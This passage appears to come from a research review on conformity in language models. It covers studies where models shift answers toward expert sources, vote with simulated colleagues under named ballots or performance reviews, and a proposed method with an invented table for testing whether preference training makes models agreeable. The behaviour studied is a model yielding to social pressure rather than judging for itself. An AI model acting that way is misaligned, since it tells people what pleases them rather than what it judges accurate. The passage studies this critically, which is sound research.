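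Bajaj and Tiganj also had one person and one language model give opposite answers, so each answer appeared once. When the tested models changed their answers, they moved towards a human expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the questions, but towards a friend's in only 28% to 40%. The models changed few answers in this test, but the direction of those changes clearly depended on who supported each answer.

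The content of the speakers' answers also matters. Hussain and Nielbo attribute a correct dissenter's benefit to the answer it gives rather than to its breaking the unanimity.

These results are evidence that models use information about sources, which is different from being agreeable. Giving an expert more weight than a friend is often sensible, and Yao and colleagues found much the same ranking of sources in base models.

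### When the group can see the vote

Normative influence, the pressure to meet other people's expectations, would be closer to agreeableness. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate it with a question that has no correct answer. The model joins a 20-person meeting that must vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt assigns it a private preference for one fruit and states that several colleagues prefer the other.

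The researchers then changed a sentence about the social setting. Four of six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was named rather than secret. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review, and four when they would continue to work with the same colleagues. Llama-3.1-70B already followed its colleagues every time under the named ballot, so its rate could not rise when the working relationship continued.

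The colleagues' opinions were the same in each comparison, so repeated text can't account for the increases. The increases might still come from role-play. A model trained on many stories about offices could predict that an employee facing a performance review would go along with the group, without having any tendency to please people in other settings. Changing the vote also doesn't make the answer less accurate, because the prompt assigned the preference and neither fruit is correct.

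An audience seems to matter less on factual questions, since the newer models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested hardly responded to being told who would see the answer. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

Bito and colleagues also compared how naming the ballot and saying that the colleagues had seen the room changed the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. The researchers suggest that the model represents normative and informational influence differently, but two sentences about different subjects would probably change the activations differently anyway.

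Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use "informational" and "normative" differently. They call a shift informational when the group names a word the model already uses, and closer to normative when the group names one the model had never written. Other participants supply the word in both cases, so the distinction is about how plausible the word already was to the model. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou state that the labels don't imply that a model feels social pressure.

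In the apple-and-banana study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't conform in any of the four social or informational comparisons. This result is not evidence about how base models behave, because Meta had trained the model well beyond pretraining to make it an assistant. Bito and colleagues call it "the base model" when they write that it has a low tendency to conform, which could easily mislead a reader looking for evidence about pretraining.

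### What learned agreeableness would look like

To show that preference training makes models more agreeable towards a group, an experimenter must measure what the speakers add to the text. The experimenter would give each checkpoint a wrong answer from six participants and, separately, the same six answers with no participants. The speaker effect is the difference between the two pushes:

speaker effect = push with speakers − push from the same text without speakers

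Preference training has taught agreeableness only if this effect is larger after it than before. The total push can't settle the matter, as these invented figures in log-odds show:

| Checkpoint | Push from text alone | Push with speakers | Speaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| After, case 1 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| After, case 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After, case 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

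In the first case, the majority has become much more persuasive, but only because the model responds more to any assertion. In the second, the speakers have gained influence. In the third, the speakers have gained just as much, but the majority's total influence has fallen because the repeated text has lost influence. Someone who measured only yielding would probably conclude that training had made the third model less agreeable.

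The third case could easily arise when comparing a base model with its instruct version, since instruct models respond less to repetition. The lower yielding rates that Zhu and colleagues found for instruct models are therefore equally compatible with an increase in agreeableness and with no change in it.

The speakers in such a test should have no claim to expertise. If preference training made the model yield more only to experts, the model might have learned to give more weight to reliable sources. An increase for strangers identified only by number would be harder to explain that way, particularly if it grew when the strangers could see the model's vote. The speakers' answers should also appear before the model gives its own, so that the test doesn't measure how readily it abandons an answer when a user returns to the question.
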